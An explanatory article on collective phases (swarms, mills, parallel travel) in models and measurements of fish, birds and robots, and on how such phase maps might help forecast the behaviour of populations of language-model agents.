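# Interaction range, collective phases and the predictability of AI agent populations

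## The question and the terms it uses

Flocks of birds, schools of fish and swarms of insects move as units although no member directs them. Each animal reacts to a few others near it, and those reactions produce the group's pattern. Biologists and physicists study this collective motion largely through computer models, in which they set a rule for individuals and observe what the group does. They have repeatedly found that a small change in how individuals respond to one another can switch the group from one type of movement to another.

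In two simulated schools of 100 fish, each fish steers away from any neighbour closer than one body length. If no neighbour is that close, it turns to match the headings of fish at a middling distance and swims towards those farther off. The schools differ only in the maximum distance at which a fish matches headings, which is 2.8 body lengths in one and 3.4 in the other. The school with the shorter distance ends up circling an empty centre, while the other travels in parallel, with all its fish pointing nearly the same way. Chan and Kanso (2025), in *Noise-Induced Collective Memory in Schooling Fish*, ran this simulation 300 times at each distance. All the runs at 2.8 circled, all the runs at 3.4 travelled in parallel, and the runs at 3.1 split about evenly between the two.

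In this model, a fish with no neighbours in range keeps its heading, apart from a random wobble, whether its alignment distance is 2.8 or 3.4. Watching a fish on its own would therefore not have shown which of the two schools it came from.

AI agents now interact in large numbers too. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that observes, decides and acts. Agents read one another's messages, pass on one another's posts and draw on the same limited resources. Suppose each agent hears from ten others, and someone raises that to thirty. The population might do slightly more of what it did before, or it might flip into a different state, as the fish do. If it can flip, a map of which settings lead to which state might help its operators see when the population is about to behave unpredictably. The companion report on agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026),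 a document on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, advises organisations that deploy several agents together to test for behaviour that emerges from their interaction, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation.

### Rules, ranges and phases

An *interaction rule* states how an individual's next move depends on what others near it are doing. Examples are "turn towards the average heading of the fish within three body lengths" and "repeat a message once half of your contacts have repeated it". The *interaction range* is how far an individual's influence reaches. For animals and vehicles, it is a distance in metres or body lengths. Software agents have no position, so their range has to be measured in contacts, messages or shared resources. For example, an agent whose posts reach ten others has a range of ten contacts. It is far from obvious that the number of contacts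 affects a population of programs in the same way that distance affects a school of fish.

A *phase* is a lasting type of group behaviour that occurs over a range of settings. Physicists use the word for ice, water and steam, each of which persists over a range of temperatures. Circling counts as a phase of the simulated school because it appears at alignment distances from 2 to 2.8 body lengths, not only at one finely tuned value. Biologists call the circling *milling*, and the circling school a mill, a torus or a vortex. A *swarm* is a group that stays together while its members point in all different directions.

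These terms are borrowed loosely from statistical physics. In *Collective motion*, a review by two physicists, Vicsek and Zafeiris (2010) point out that phase transitions in the full sense make sense only as the number of units approaches infinity, whereas animal groups typically have between a few dozen and a few thousand members. They keep the vocabulary because a group of a few dozen can still pass from disorder to order. The terms can be used in the same way for experiments with fifty or a hundred AI agents, but the sharp borders of a textbook phase diagram will look blurred in groups of that size.

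To tell phases apart, researchers compute an *order parameter*, a number that comes from the whole group. The usual one for moving groups treats each individual's heading as an arrow of length one, adds up the arrows and divides the length of the sum by the number of individuals:

P = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / N

If all the fish point the same way, P is 1. If they point in random directions, the arrows mostly cancel and P is near 0; for a hundred fish, it is typically about 0.1. P is also 0 for four fish circling a point and heading north, east, south and west at some instant, so it cannot distinguish a mill from a swarm. Chan and Kanso therefore also use M, which measures rotation about the group's centre. On a flat surface, this amounts to scoring each fish +1 if it is moving anticlockwise round the centre and −1 if clockwise, averaging the scores and dropping the sign. M is near 1 in a mill.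 It is low in a parallel group because the fish to the left of the centre cancel those to the right. Both numbers are low for a swarm, only M is high for a mill, and only P is high for a parallel group.

Groups of AI agents need their own order parameters. If the agents answer yes or no, a natural choice is the absolute difference between the shares giving each answer. A population of 100 that splits 70 to 30 scores 0.4, an even split scores 0, and unanimity scores 1 whichever answer the agents chose.

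A *transition* is a change from one phase to another as a setting varies, such as the school's change from milling to parallel travel somewhere between 2.8 and 3.4 body lengths. The *tipping point* is the value of the setting at which the transition happens. The order parameter jumps in an abrupt transition, as the volume of water does when it freezes, and rises continuously from zero in a gradual one.

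*Bistability* means that a group can settle into either of two lasting states under the same settings. For example, the simulated school at 3.1 body lengths ends up milling in one run and travelling in parallel in the next. *Hysteresis* means that the group's state depends on its past settings as well as its present ones. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002) give the standard example in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*. As they widened the alignment distance step by step, their simulated group went from swarm to mill to parallel travel, but when they narrowed it again, the group returned to a swarm without milling.

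Chan and Kanso warn that a group can show hysteresis without being bistable. A group with two stable states will show hysteresis, but so can a group with only one stable state at nearly every setting, if random fluctuations near the tipping point make it slow to leave the state it was in. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to reverse an unwanted change, because a group in a second stable state may need intervention to change back, whereas a slow group will eventually do so on its own.

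### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call a population of agents unpredictable can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement about whether such populations can be forecast comes from running these together:

- (a) The group does something that isolated tests of its members did not suggest.
- (b) The outcome differs between runs with the same settings.
- (c) A small change of settings produces an abrupt change in the group.

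Group behaviour can be predictable from earlier runs without being predictable from tests of isolated individuals. At an alignment distance of 2 body lengths, the simulated school mills in every run and keeps milling, so someone who has watched it once can forecast the next run quite safely. But nobody would have expected the mill from examining only solitary fish, since a solitary fish in the model swims more or less straight ahead. The appearance of a new phase therefore implies that isolated tests missed something, but not that behaviour varies, or stays the same, between runs.

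How safely a population's behavior can be forecast depends on what the forecast is about. Couzin and colleagues note that the direction in which a mill rotates is random, so even when a group is certain to mill, a forecast that it will mill clockwise fails about half the time. Similarly, it may be certain that agents will settle on a common answer but unpredictable which answer they will choose.

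Abrupt change and variation between runs can also occur separately. Water at normal pressure freezes abruptly but predictably at 0 °C. If ten agents ignore one another and each answers yes half the time, repeated runs will produce anything from two to eight yeses, even though there is no phase transition. This variation shrinks relative to the size of the group as the group grows. With a thousand such agents, the yeses will nearly always make up between 47 and 53 per cent. When members copy one another, the variation may not shrink in this way. At 3.1 body lengths, the whole simulated school either mills or travels in parallel, depending on chance events in the run.

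All three kinds of trouble can therefore occur together at a tipping point, which makes a phase map attractive as a warning device. It would show where abrupt changes lie and where runs are likely to disagree, but intuition is a poor guide to drawing it. Couzin observes in *Collective cognition in animal groups* that verbal argument alone is seldom a reliable way to get from individual to group behaviour, which is why the field relies heavily on simulation.

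### Language-model agents and two ways of testing them

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats until the reply is complete. In an agent, another program writes a description of the current situation (the *prompt*), passes it to the model, and carries out the action named in the reply, such as sharing a post or sending a message. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce "yes" one time and "no" the next. The agent's behaviour is therefore properly described by a probability for each possible action.

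Operators can reduce the randomness through a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make replies repeatable, but they often still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to the way servers process many users' requests together. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. The number of requests in a batch can change that order, and the tiny numerical difference that results occasionally changes which token is most probable. Users can't predict the load on the server, so to them the variation is random.

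However, random draws can look like a fixed rule if nearly all the probability is on one action. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the prompt stated a scoring rule under which siding with most of one's neighbours was best, and four current models did so in all 256 queries. How much an agent's actions vary has to be measured for each situation.

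There are two ways to make such a measurement on a single agent. An *isolated test* gives the agent a task with no information about other agents and records what it does. Most ordinary evaluations of AI systems take this form. A *response measured in context* is the probability of each action when the prompt states that a given number of neighbours are doing a given thing. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, define this response exactly for agents that decide whether to share a post. Their f(m, k) is the probability that an agent following k accounts will, in a single decision, choose to share the post when told that m of those accounts have already shared it. To estimate it, they fix the post, m and k, give the model the same prompt 200 times and take the fraction of yes answers, which has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage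 points. They repeat this for other values of m and k.

Both procedures involve one agent at a time. When a response is measured in context, the neighbours appear only as numbers in the prompt and need not exist. An isolated test differs from the case m = 0, because "none of your ten contacts has shared this" is information about other agents, and an agent may well react to it.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose two kinds of agent each share a certain post with probability 0.1 when the prompt mentions nobody else. The first kind ignores its contacts, while the second shares with probability 0.9 once at least one contact has shared. Isolated tests will rate the two as identical. Each kind is then placed in a large population where every agent has ten contacts and first decides alone. About a tenth of each population shares the post, and among agents that ignore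 their contacts that fraction does not grow. In the other population, the chance that at least one of an agent's ten contacts has shared is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and after one more round of decisions roughly 63 per cent of the agents have shared the post. The isolated test correctly measured how each agent behaves alone but could not predict how the group would behave, whereas a few hundred queries with m = 1 would have revealed the difference before any population was built.

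Such a measurement is hard to make for animals and people. Baumann and Starnini point out that researchers mostly have to infer from observation how a person responds to the people around them, whereas they can query a language model as often as they like and vary one part of its surroundings while holding the rest fixed. But the prompt in the measurement must contain everything the agent responds to in the population. That may include the wording of the post, a memory of earlier exchanges, an assigned personality or the number of contacts. Anything the measurement leaves out may cause errors in the forecast.

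### Two words with double meanings

Research on flocks and research on AI share two terms but use them differently. One is *alignment*, which in models of flocks means matching a neighbour's direction of motion, or "heading alignment". In AI safety it usually means agreement between an AI system's values and human ones, or "value alignment". *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the word in a third sense, for agents that come to give the same answer as one another. A population of agents that unanimously picks a harmful course of action is aligned in this third sense but fails at value alignment.

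*Polarised* is worse, because its two meanings are almost opposite. The members of a polarised flock move in nearly the same direction, with polarisation P close to 1. A polarised public has divided into opposing groups, and Baumann and Starnini use "polarization" in this sense when they list it alongside consensus as something populations do. If half of a flock flew north and half flew south, a political scientist might well call it polarised, although its P would be zero. For the political sense, "split into camps" avoids the confusion.

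## How three distance zones produce swarms, mills and parallel groups

Models that give each animal zones of repulsion, heading alignment and attraction go back to the early 1980s. In *Interplay of sync and swarm*, Sar, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2025) trace them to Aoki, whose simulated fish schools typically had eight members and at most 32, and held together without a leader. Physicists later kept only the alignment. In the 1995 model by Vicsek and co-workers, each particle takes the average heading of its neighbours, with some random error. Couzin and colleagues point out that such particles cannot stay together as a group once there is any error, so the simulation has to confine them to a fixed space. Their own 2002 model restores repulsion and attraction. Biologists have since fitted similar zones to the tracks of real animals, including the surf scoter, a sea duck.

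### One animal, one time step

Each simulated animal is a point that moves through three-dimensional space at constant speed. Its zone of repulsion extends to the repulsion radius, rᵣ. The zone of orientation extends from rᵣ to the alignment radius, rₒ, and the zone of attraction extends from rₒ to the attraction radius, rₐ. In the two outer zones, the animal can't detect others inside a cone behind it. A field of view of 270° leaves a blind cone 90° wide.

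Every 0.1 seconds, about the time a fish takes to respond, the program computes a desired direction for each animal. The formulas use arrows of length one, where uⱼ points from the animal towards neighbour j and vⱼ points the way neighbour j is heading. The sign Σ means adding up the arrows for all the neighbours in a zone.

- Repulsion: dᵣ = −Σ uⱼ
- Heading alignment: dₒ = Σ vⱼ
- Attraction: dₐ = Σ uⱼ

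If even one neighbour is inside the repulsion radius, the animal heads away from it and ignores everyone farther off. If that zone is empty, an animal with neighbours in both outer zones heads in the average of the two zones' directions, d = ½(dₒ + dₐ), and an animal with neighbours in only one of them follows that zone's formula. If it detects nobody, or if the direction vectors cancel exactly, it keeps its heading.

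For example, an animal might be heading north, with an alignment radius of 3 units and an attraction radius of 14. One neighbour is 2 units to its east and heading east, and another is 6 units to its north. Then dₒ points east and dₐ points north, so the desired direction is north-east. If a third animal comes within 0.8 units on the east side, the desired direction becomes due west, whatever the other two are doing.

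Before the animal moves, the program rotates its desired direction by a small random angle, which represents errors of sensing and movement. In the main simulations, this angle has a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, or about 3°. The animal then turns towards this new direction, but no faster than its turning rate allows. At 40° per second it can turn 4° in a step, so the animal in the example would need 12 steps to face north-east. At a speed of 3 units per second, the tightest circle it can travel has a radius of about 4.3 units, so an animal drawn towards the middle of a compact group will tend to overshoot.

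### Telling a mill from a parallel group

Couzin and colleagues describe the group with the polarisation P and with the angular momentum m, which measures rotation much as M does:

m = |c₁ × v₁ + c₂ × v₂ + … + c_N × v_N| / N

Here cᵢ is an arrow of length one from the group's centre towards individual i, and × is the cross product. On a flat surface, the cross product of two such arrows is a number between −1 and +1. It is +1 for an individual circling the centre anticlockwise, −1 for one circling clockwise, and 0 for one moving straight towards or away from the centre. In coordinates, with east first and north second, (a, b) × (c, d) = ad − bc.

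Four individuals, placed one unit to the east, north, west and south of the centre, are enough to see how the numbers work.

| Position | Heading when parallel | c × v | Heading when circling | c × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East (1, 0) | North (0, 1) | +1 | North (0, 1) | +1 |
| North (0, 1) | North (0, 1) | 0 | West (−1, 0) | +1 |
| West (−1, 0) | North (0, 1) | −1 | South (0, −1) | +1 |
| South (0, −1) | North (0, 1) | 0 | East (1, 0) | +1 |

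The four parallel headings add up to (0, 4), which has length 4, so P = 4/4 = 1. Their cross products add up to zero, so m = 0. When the four are circling, their headings cancel, so P = 0, and their cross products add up to 4, so m = 4/4 = 1.

### The map of phases

To draw their map, Couzin and colleagues simulated 100 individuals with a repulsion radius of 1 and a field of view of 270°, and varied the widths of the two outer zones between 0 and about 14 units. They ran each combination 30 times from random positions and headings, and measured P and m once both had settled. That always happened within 5,000 steps, or 8.3 minutes of simulated time. Four phases appeared:

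| Phase | P | m | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | Low | Low | Little or no zone of orientation |
| Mill | Low | High | Fairly narrow zone of orientation, fairly wide zone of attraction |
| Dynamic parallel group | High | Low | Zone of orientation of middling width, zone of attraction middling or wide |
| Highly parallel group | Very high | Low | Wide zone of orientation |

When both outer zones were narrow, the group broke up in more than half of the runs. In one kind of parallel group, called dynamic, members keep changing places, and the group's density and shape fluctuate much as in real flocks. In the other kind, called highly parallel, members rarely change position. In nature, mosquitoes and midges form swarms, and barracuda, jack and tuna form mills in open water.

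The phases also differ in how far one individual's influence spreads. If a fish in a parallel group turns sharply to avoid a predator, its neighbours turn to match it, then their neighbours do the same, carrying the turn well beyond the alignment radius. In a swarm, where headings vary widely, the same turn spreads poorly. The range of a single interaction is therefore a bad guide to how far a disturbance will spread unless the group's phase is also known.

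The borders on the map also depend on field of view, noise, turning rate and group size, which the map holds fixed. With a full 360° field of view, mills occur only in a very small region. A blind cone enlarges that region but makes the group more likely to fragment, and at a field of view of about 230° groups commonly break up whatever the widths of the zones. With almost no noise, highly parallel groups form in much of the region where dynamic parallel groups form under moderate noise. Strong noise produces swarm-like behaviour over most of the map. When individuals turn faster, all the patterns appear at narrower zone widths. All four phases occurred at every group size that Couzin and colleagues analysed, from 10 to 100, but the regions for mills and dynamic parallel groups tended to shrink as groups got smaller. A group could therefore change phase by losing members, even if no individual's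 rules changed.

Sprecher and Brockmann have put a two-dimensional version with 200 individuals online, where readers can change the radii and the blind spot and watch mills form and collide. *Visual collective behaviors on spherical robots* (2024) reports a similar map for ten physical, ball-shaped robots, with the strengths of alignment and attraction as its axes instead of distances. The robots milled when alignment was strong (above 0.15 on the experiment's scale) and attraction was not, and they swarmed when alignment was weak (below 0.06). At one setting with both forces strong, the group was bistable. Time delays also caused some collisions, which the robots resolved as they went on.

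### What the group's past does

Every run used to make the 2002 map started from random headings. Real groups start from whatever they were doing before, so Couzin and colleagues also changed the alignment radius while a group was moving. They fixed the attraction radius at 14 and changed the alignment radius slightly every 2,000 steps (200 seconds of simulated time). They did this with the alignment radius increasing and with it decreasing, and averaged the results over 15 repetitions.

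As the alignment radius increased, the group was a swarm at values close to 1, the edge of the zone of repulsion. As the radius approached 1.5, m rose rapidly and the group became a mill. Beyond 2.5, m fell, the polarisation P rose and the group travelled in parallel. When the radius was then decreased, the group kept travelling in parallel down to 1.5, and m stayed low. Below 1.5, P collapsed and the group became a swarm again without forming a mill.

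At an alignment radius of 2, the same 100 individuals following the same rules either circle or travel in parallel, depending on whether their radius was previously smaller or larger. The individuals store no record of their earlier radius. That radius affects them only through their current positions and headings, which they react to at the next step. Researchers have since found groups of language-model agents that keep an earlier opinion in a comparable way.

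Getting the mill back would require narrowing the alignment radius below 1.5, waiting for the group to become a swarm, and then widening the radius again.

### Runs that end differently at the same setting

Chan and Kanso returned to this model in 2025 to find out where the memory comes from. Their school matches the 2002 one in size, repulsion radius and field of view. Their only change to the rule was to always give alignment and attraction equal weight, whereas the 2002 formula gives more weight to the zone with more neighbours.

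They first mapped the phases, with 50 runs for each pair of alignment and attraction radii. Once the attraction radius exceeded about 7 body lengths, increasing it further made little difference. It has to be large enough to hold the school together, but beyond that, the phase depends almost entirely on the alignment radius. So a population can be very sensitive to one range of influence and barely affected by another, and this difference is not apparent from the wording of the rules.

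Along the alignment axis, rotation increased smoothly from swarm to mill. At the border between mill and parallel travel, near 3.1 body lengths, P jumped and rotation collapsed. Couzin and colleagues had called all the transitions sharp, so the two papers differ on the one from swarm to mill.

At a radius of 4, somewhat above the border, schools still mill for a while before they straighten out. The larger the radius, the sooner the mill breaks up. An observer who stopped watching early would record a mill at a radius where mills do not last.

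Chan and Kanso explain this delay, and the even split between runs at 3.1, with an equation for the polarisation alone:

dP = rP(1 − P) dt + σ dW

The number r is the alignment radius minus its value at the border, 3.1. The last term adds random kicks of strength σ. The first term pushes P towards 0, which represents the mill in this equation, when r is negative, and towards 1, parallel travel, when r is positive. At r = 0 there is no push, and only the random kicks move P. Close to the border the push is so weak that a run of limited length may well end in a state that a longer run would leave, so the school can show hysteresis without being bistable.

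Their case against true bistability is persuasive but incomplete, as they acknowledge. They chose the equation because its solutions resemble the school's behavior. To prove their case, they would have to derive the equations for P and m from the rules the fish follow, which is hard.

They also repeated the hysteresis experiment at three noise levels, giving the school 400 time units at each setting. At the lowest level (0.01), the school went from swarm to mill to parallel travel as the radius widened, but once parallel it never returned to milling. At 0.05, close to the noise in the 2002 model, it mostly went straight from parallel travel to a swarm as the radius narrowed again. At 0.10 the mill disappeared, and the school switched between swarm and parallel travel at nearly the same radius in both directions. Noise can thus make a group's behaviour depend less on its history, but the level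 that removed this dependence also removed the mill.

The border falls in different places in the two versions of the model. Couzin and colleagues found that the mill gave way at about 2.5 body lengths. Chan and Kanso found 3.1 at low noise and a higher value at the noise level nearest to the original. Their versions differ in the weighting of the zones and in the attraction radius (10 instead of 14), among other details. Using one version's border for the other would give an error of more than half a body length, although both use the same three rules. A phase map applies to the exact system that produced it, so its numbers need checking even after a change that looks harmless.

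### Mills without heading alignment

In the zonal model, mills form when individuals match one another's headings over a short distance, but models without any heading-matching rule also produce mills. Seeing animals mill is therefore not enough to conclude that they are matching headings.

D'Orsogna, Chuang and colleagues, in *The road to catastrophe*, simulated particles that only attract and repel one another. Each particle has a motor and friction, which together bring it to a preferred speed. The force between two particles at distance r comes from the energy

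U(r) = Cᵣ e^(−r/ℓᵣ) − Cₐ e^(−r/ℓₐ)

where Cᵣ and Cₐ are the strengths of repulsion and attraction and ℓᵣ and ℓₐ are their ranges. When repulsion is stronger but attraction reaches farther, particles avoid close neighbours and approach distant ones, as in the zonal model. At moderate motor strengths, they can form vortices with an empty core.

One border on their map can be calculated from the energy formula without simulation. Integrating U over the plane gives 2π(Cᵣℓᵣ² − Cₐℓₐ²). If the total is negative, attraction outweighs repulsion overall and the group packs more tightly as it grows. If it is positive, a slow-moving group keeps its spacing however many particles join. With Cᵣ = 1, Cₐ = 0.5 and ℓₐ = 2, the sign changes at ℓᵣ = √2 (about 1.41). D'Orsogna and colleagues simulated both sides. At ℓᵣ = 0.5 the vortex shrank as they went from 100 particles to 300, and at 1.5 the energy per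 particle levelled off as the group grew. Two particles repel up close and attract at a distance in both cases, so one would need to measure the exact force between a pair to predict from the formula how a large group behaves.

The same attraction and repulsion can also support parallel travel. *Stability Analysis of Flock and Mill Rings for 2nd Order Models* (Albi, Balagué and colleagues, 2013) defines two solutions of the same equations, both with particles evenly spaced on a circle and moving at the same speed. The particles all move in the same direction in the flock ring, while in the mill ring they move around the circle. *Graph-Induced Rotational Twisted States in Systems of Identical Oscillators* (2026) refers to a proof that flocking and milling coexist as stable solutions in a model of this type. Chan and Kanso could not find this true bistability in the zonal model.

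The effect of blind zones on milling depends on the model. A blind cone of 90° helps mills form in the zonal model, but much smaller blind zones destroyed the mill when Newman and Sayama (2007), in *The Effect of Sensory Blind Zones on Milling Behavior*, added them to the model with only attraction and repulsion. With 500 particles, a blind angle of about 5° brought the middle of the mill to a standstill while the outside kept circling. At about 11°, the outside became disordered as well. Larger groups were more sensitive than smaller ones.

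Newman and Sayama trace the difference to speed. Their particles can stop, and in a dense mill, the push from neighbours behind a particle helps keep it moving against the push from those in front. A blind zone removes the push from behind. Animals in the zonal model always move at full speed, so they cannot stall. An operator who saw only the circling group would not know whether a wider field of view would strengthen or weaken the mill.

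Much cruder rules can also produce a mill, or rotating ring. Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, studied robots with one forward-facing sensor that detects only whether another robot is in view. Each robot drives at constant speed, turning one way when it detects another robot and the other way when it doesn't. They varied factors including the number of robots and the distance and angle of view, ran each combination several times, and mapped the share of runs that produced a mill. The map therefore separates settings that produce mills reliably from those that produce them only by chance. Preliminary trials with real robots agreed with the reliable regions.

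At the opposite extreme, agents only match headings. In *Cohesion from Action-Dependent Perception in Decision-Based Active Matter* (Giraldo-Barreto and Holubec, 2026), each agent chooses between turning left, turning right and going straight on. For each option, it considers up to seven of the nearest neighbours it would then see, and it picks the direction in which its heading would best match theirs. Since agents prefer directions with well-matched neighbours in view, they stay together without any attraction rule. With a field of view of 75°, turns of 75° to 90° and moderate noise, 200 agents formed a rotating swirl. They never kept rotating with a field of view of 210°, or with the narrow view if the rule allowed them to turn towards a direction in which they would see nobody.

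These swirls occasionally reverse direction, and larger groups do so less often. In observation windows of equal length, a swirl of 200 agents reversed about 20 times on average, one of 400 about 3 times, and one of 600 less than once. With 1,000 agents, Giraldo-Barreto and Holubec saw one reversal across 25 runs, and with 2,000 they saw none. A reversal requires many agents to turn together, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

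Vicsek and Zafeiris point out that reproducing a pattern in a model does not show that animals follow the model's rules, since other rules may produce the same pattern. Predictions require the same caution, because two groups in the same phase may respond in opposite ways to the same change. Recognising a phase is therefore of limited use for prediction without knowing the rule behind it.

### Which kind of unpredictability each result shows

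The three senses of "unpredictable" come apart in these models.

| Result | (a) Missed by isolated tests | (b) Differs between runs | (c) Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonal model, well inside the milling region | Yes | Only in the direction of rotation | No |
| Zonal model, from milling to parallel travel | Yes | Yes, near the border | Yes |
| Zonal model, narrowing the alignment radius again | Yes | Yes, if the groups have different pasts | Yes, when the parallel group collapses |
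| Attraction and repulsion only, flock or mill | Yes | Yes, depending on the start | Not at issue |
| Attraction and repulsion only, small blind zones | Yes | Not the main effect | Yes |
| Swirls of agents that only match headings | Yes | In direction, mostly in small groups | At low noise, but gradual at high noise |

Hysteresis fits sense (b), different outcomes under the same settings, only if "settings" means present settings. When the alignment radius is between 1.5 and 2.5, we can forecast the group quite well if we know whether the radius has been increasing or decreasing, but not from its present value alone.

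Some cases of circling can be found by testing a single unit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous vortex formation by microswimmers with retarded attractions*, used a laser to steer microscopic particles towards a fixed target, with a delay between detecting the target's position and reacting to it. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a single particle jittered about beside the target. With a delay of 1.14 seconds, it circled the target, occasionally reversing direction. Once the delay passed a threshold, the angle at which the particle moved past the target grew gradually from zero, without a jump. Groups of these particles also circle, as anyone who had tested one particle with its target would have expected.

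In that experiment, unlike an ordinary isolated test, the particle had something to react to. A similar test would distinguish zonal-model fish with alignment radii of 2.8 and 3.4 body lengths, which are indistinguishable when alone. If each fish has a single dummy neighbour 3.1 body lengths ahead, heading east, the fish with the shorter radius swims towards the dummy, while the other turns east. This reveals the difference in the rule, but finding its effect on the group still requires simulating the whole school.

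## What measurements of real birds and fish show

Couzin and colleagues chose the radii for their 2002 phase map rather than measuring them in animals. To place a real flock or school on such a map, researchers have to track its members and work out how each responds to the others. Researchers who have done this confirm that one school can pass through several phases, but their measurements in several species contradict the interaction rule the map is based on.

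### Zones measured in a flock of ducks

Surf scoters winter off the coasts of North America, where flocks of hundreds swim across the surface before diving for mussels. A floating flock is flat and well spaced, so its members are much easier to track than birds in the air. In *Inferring individual rules from collective behavior*, Lukeman, Li and Edelstein-Keshet (2010) photographed flocks of up to about 200 scoters in Vancouver three times a second. They reconstructed 13 sequences containing more than 75,000 bird positions in total.

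They then plotted where a typical bird's neighbours were. The plot showed an empty disc around the bird, surrounded by a dense ring of neighbours at 1.45 body lengths, the mean distance to the nearest neighbour. Neighbours were most common directly ahead and behind. Birds side by side swam nearly parallel, whereas a bird that came too close behind another veered sideways. Headings agreed less and less as the distance between birds increased beyond two body lengths. Lukeman and colleagues take this decline as evidence that neighbours align their headings with each other. If the birds had only been steering for the same feeding ground, distant pairs would have agreed as well as close ones.

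To find the rule, they simulated ducks with zones whose radii came from the data, and searched for the force strengths that best reproduced the map of neighbour positions. Repulsion and attraction alone gave the right spacing but did not favour the positions ahead and behind. Adding heading alignment improved the match but did not fix this problem. A 45° blind sector at the back moved the surplus of neighbours to the sides, and making birds react more strongly to whatever was in front flattened the empty disc into an ellipse. The model that worked combined all three zones with an extra pull and push from only the nearest bird within 30° of straight ahead. Its best-fitting weights were 8.5 for repulsion, 1.2 for attraction, 0.74 for alignment and 0.08 for the frontal force. Without the frontal force, the model puts neighbours in the wrong places, even though that force is only about a hundredth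 as strong as repulsion.

This fit reproduces the spacing inside a flock that is already travelling in parallel. It does not show that scoters mill, or that they would start to if one of their zones changed width. Lukeman and colleagues did not vary the radii to look for other phases. They did see flocks occasionally lose their common direction, and they suggest that scoters adjust their zones to circumstances, but they call this evidence casual observation. Scoters may not mill easily, because they reportedly keep turning their heads and watch their neighbours on all sides, and in the 2002 model animals with a full field of view mill only in a very small region of the map. This is only a hint, because the simulated scoters can change speed and the animals in the 2002 model cannot.

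### From measured turns to a map of phases

Researchers in Toulouse and their colleagues have gone the whole way from tracked fish to a phase map. Gautrais and co-workers filmed barred flagtails in a round tank four metres wide, in groups of up to 30, and extracted a formula for how sharply a fish turns in response to its neighbours. Calovi, Lopez and colleagues (2013), in *Swarming, Schooling, Milling*, put that formula into a simulation of 100 fish in open water. Each fish aims for a turning rate equal to the average, over its neighbours, of

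k_V v sin φ + k_P d sin θ

Here v is the fish's speed, d the distance to the neighbour, φ the angle between their headings, and θ the angle between the fish's heading and the direction to the neighbour. The first term turns the fish to match the neighbour's heading, and the second turns it towards the neighbour's position. In the experiments, k_V was 2.7 per metre and k_P was 0.41 per metre per second. A fish's neighbours are the fish immediately surrounding it, however far away they are.

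Under this rule, alignment gradually gives way to attraction as distance grows, with no sharp boundary between them. Their maximum strengths are equal at d = k_V v / k_P, which is about 1.3 metres for a fish swimming at 0.2 metres per second. At 0.8 metres per second it is about 5.3 metres, which is wider than the tank. This distance is the flagtails' closest equivalent of an alignment radius, and it increases with their speed.

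With the measured values, the simulated school changed from a swarm to parallel travel as its speed rose, and never milled markedly. Calovi and colleagues then multiplied each fish's response to a neighbour by 1 + cos θ, which doubles it for a neighbour straight ahead and cancels it for one straight behind. The experiments had produced too little data to show whether flagtails respond more to neighbours ahead of them. With this weighting, the map gained a large milling region and a further phase, called winding, in which the school stretches into a line that doubles back on itself. Near the border between milling and parallel travel, a school switched back and forth between the two while the settings stayed the same.

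Even with the frontal preference, flagtails with the measured strengths of alignment and attraction fall in the parallel region at the speeds mapped. Calovi and colleagues fitted the border between the parallel and milling regions with the formula β = 3.22√γ − 2.23, where β and γ are rescaled strengths of alignment and attraction. By that formula, attraction would have to be roughly three times as strong as measured for the school to reach the border. Milling in this map therefore depends on a frontal preference that could not be detected in the data and on stronger attraction than was measured. The measurements support the transition from swarm to parallel travel much better.

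Stronger alignment can even destroy order. A later paper, *The impact of individual perceptual and cognitive factors on collective states*, shows this in another model based on fish data, where each fish responds to only one or two neighbours. With one neighbour and an attraction strength of about 0.03, the school mills at alignment strengths from 0.01 to 0.1 and travels in parallel from 0.12 to 0.3. Above 0.3 it becomes a swarm because the fish turn too far at each step. When fish respond to two neighbours, about half as much attraction is enough to coordinate the school.

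### Schools that switch between phases

Milling is easier to establish by watching fish than by fitting models to them. In *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish*, Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues (2013) filmed golden shiners about 5 cm long for 56 minutes at a time in a shallow tank, 2.1 by 1.2 metres. They counted a school as parallel when its polarisation was above 0.65 and its rotation below 0.35, as milling when its rotation was above 0.65 and its polarisation below 0.35, and as a swarm when both were below 0.35. Schools of every size showed all three phases, but in very different proportions.

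| Fish in the school | Time parallel | Time milling | Switches per minute | Longest mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57% | 3% | 2.0 | 17 seconds |
| 70 | 26% | 18% | 1.4 | 110 seconds |
| 150 | 18% | 36% | 1.2 | 708 seconds |
| 300 | 5% | 45% | 0.8 | 1,245 seconds |

Schools of all sizes spent about a tenth of their time as swarms and 31 to 44 per cent of it between phases.

Larger schools also fill more of the tank, so the walls might have caused the milling. Tunstrøm and colleagues checked this by putting 30 fish in a tank with about a tenth of the area, and they milled no more than before. They also ran the 2002 model without walls at the same four group sizes. Like the real schools, the simulated groups were mostly parallel with 30 members and milled more as they grew. This is a success for the model, since nobody had fitted it to shiners.

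Tunstrøm and colleagues compared each fish's speed with how well the fish within about three body lengths of it were aligned, and found almost the same relationship at every group size. The shiners may therefore follow the same local rules in a school of 30 as in one of 300. If so, someone who had measured those rules perfectly in the smaller school would still need to know the number of fish to forecast the phase.

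The recordings also show how switches between phases begin. When a parallel school runs into a wall, the leading fish slow down and lose their common heading, and the school often becomes a swarm. In open water, a few fish at the front may turn back far enough to see the tail of the school. They follow it, closing the loop, and the school begins milling. Most disturbances do not cause a switch. Of 4,119 departures into the intermediate range that lasted more than a second, 47 per cent ended in a new phase, and in the rest the school returned to its old one.

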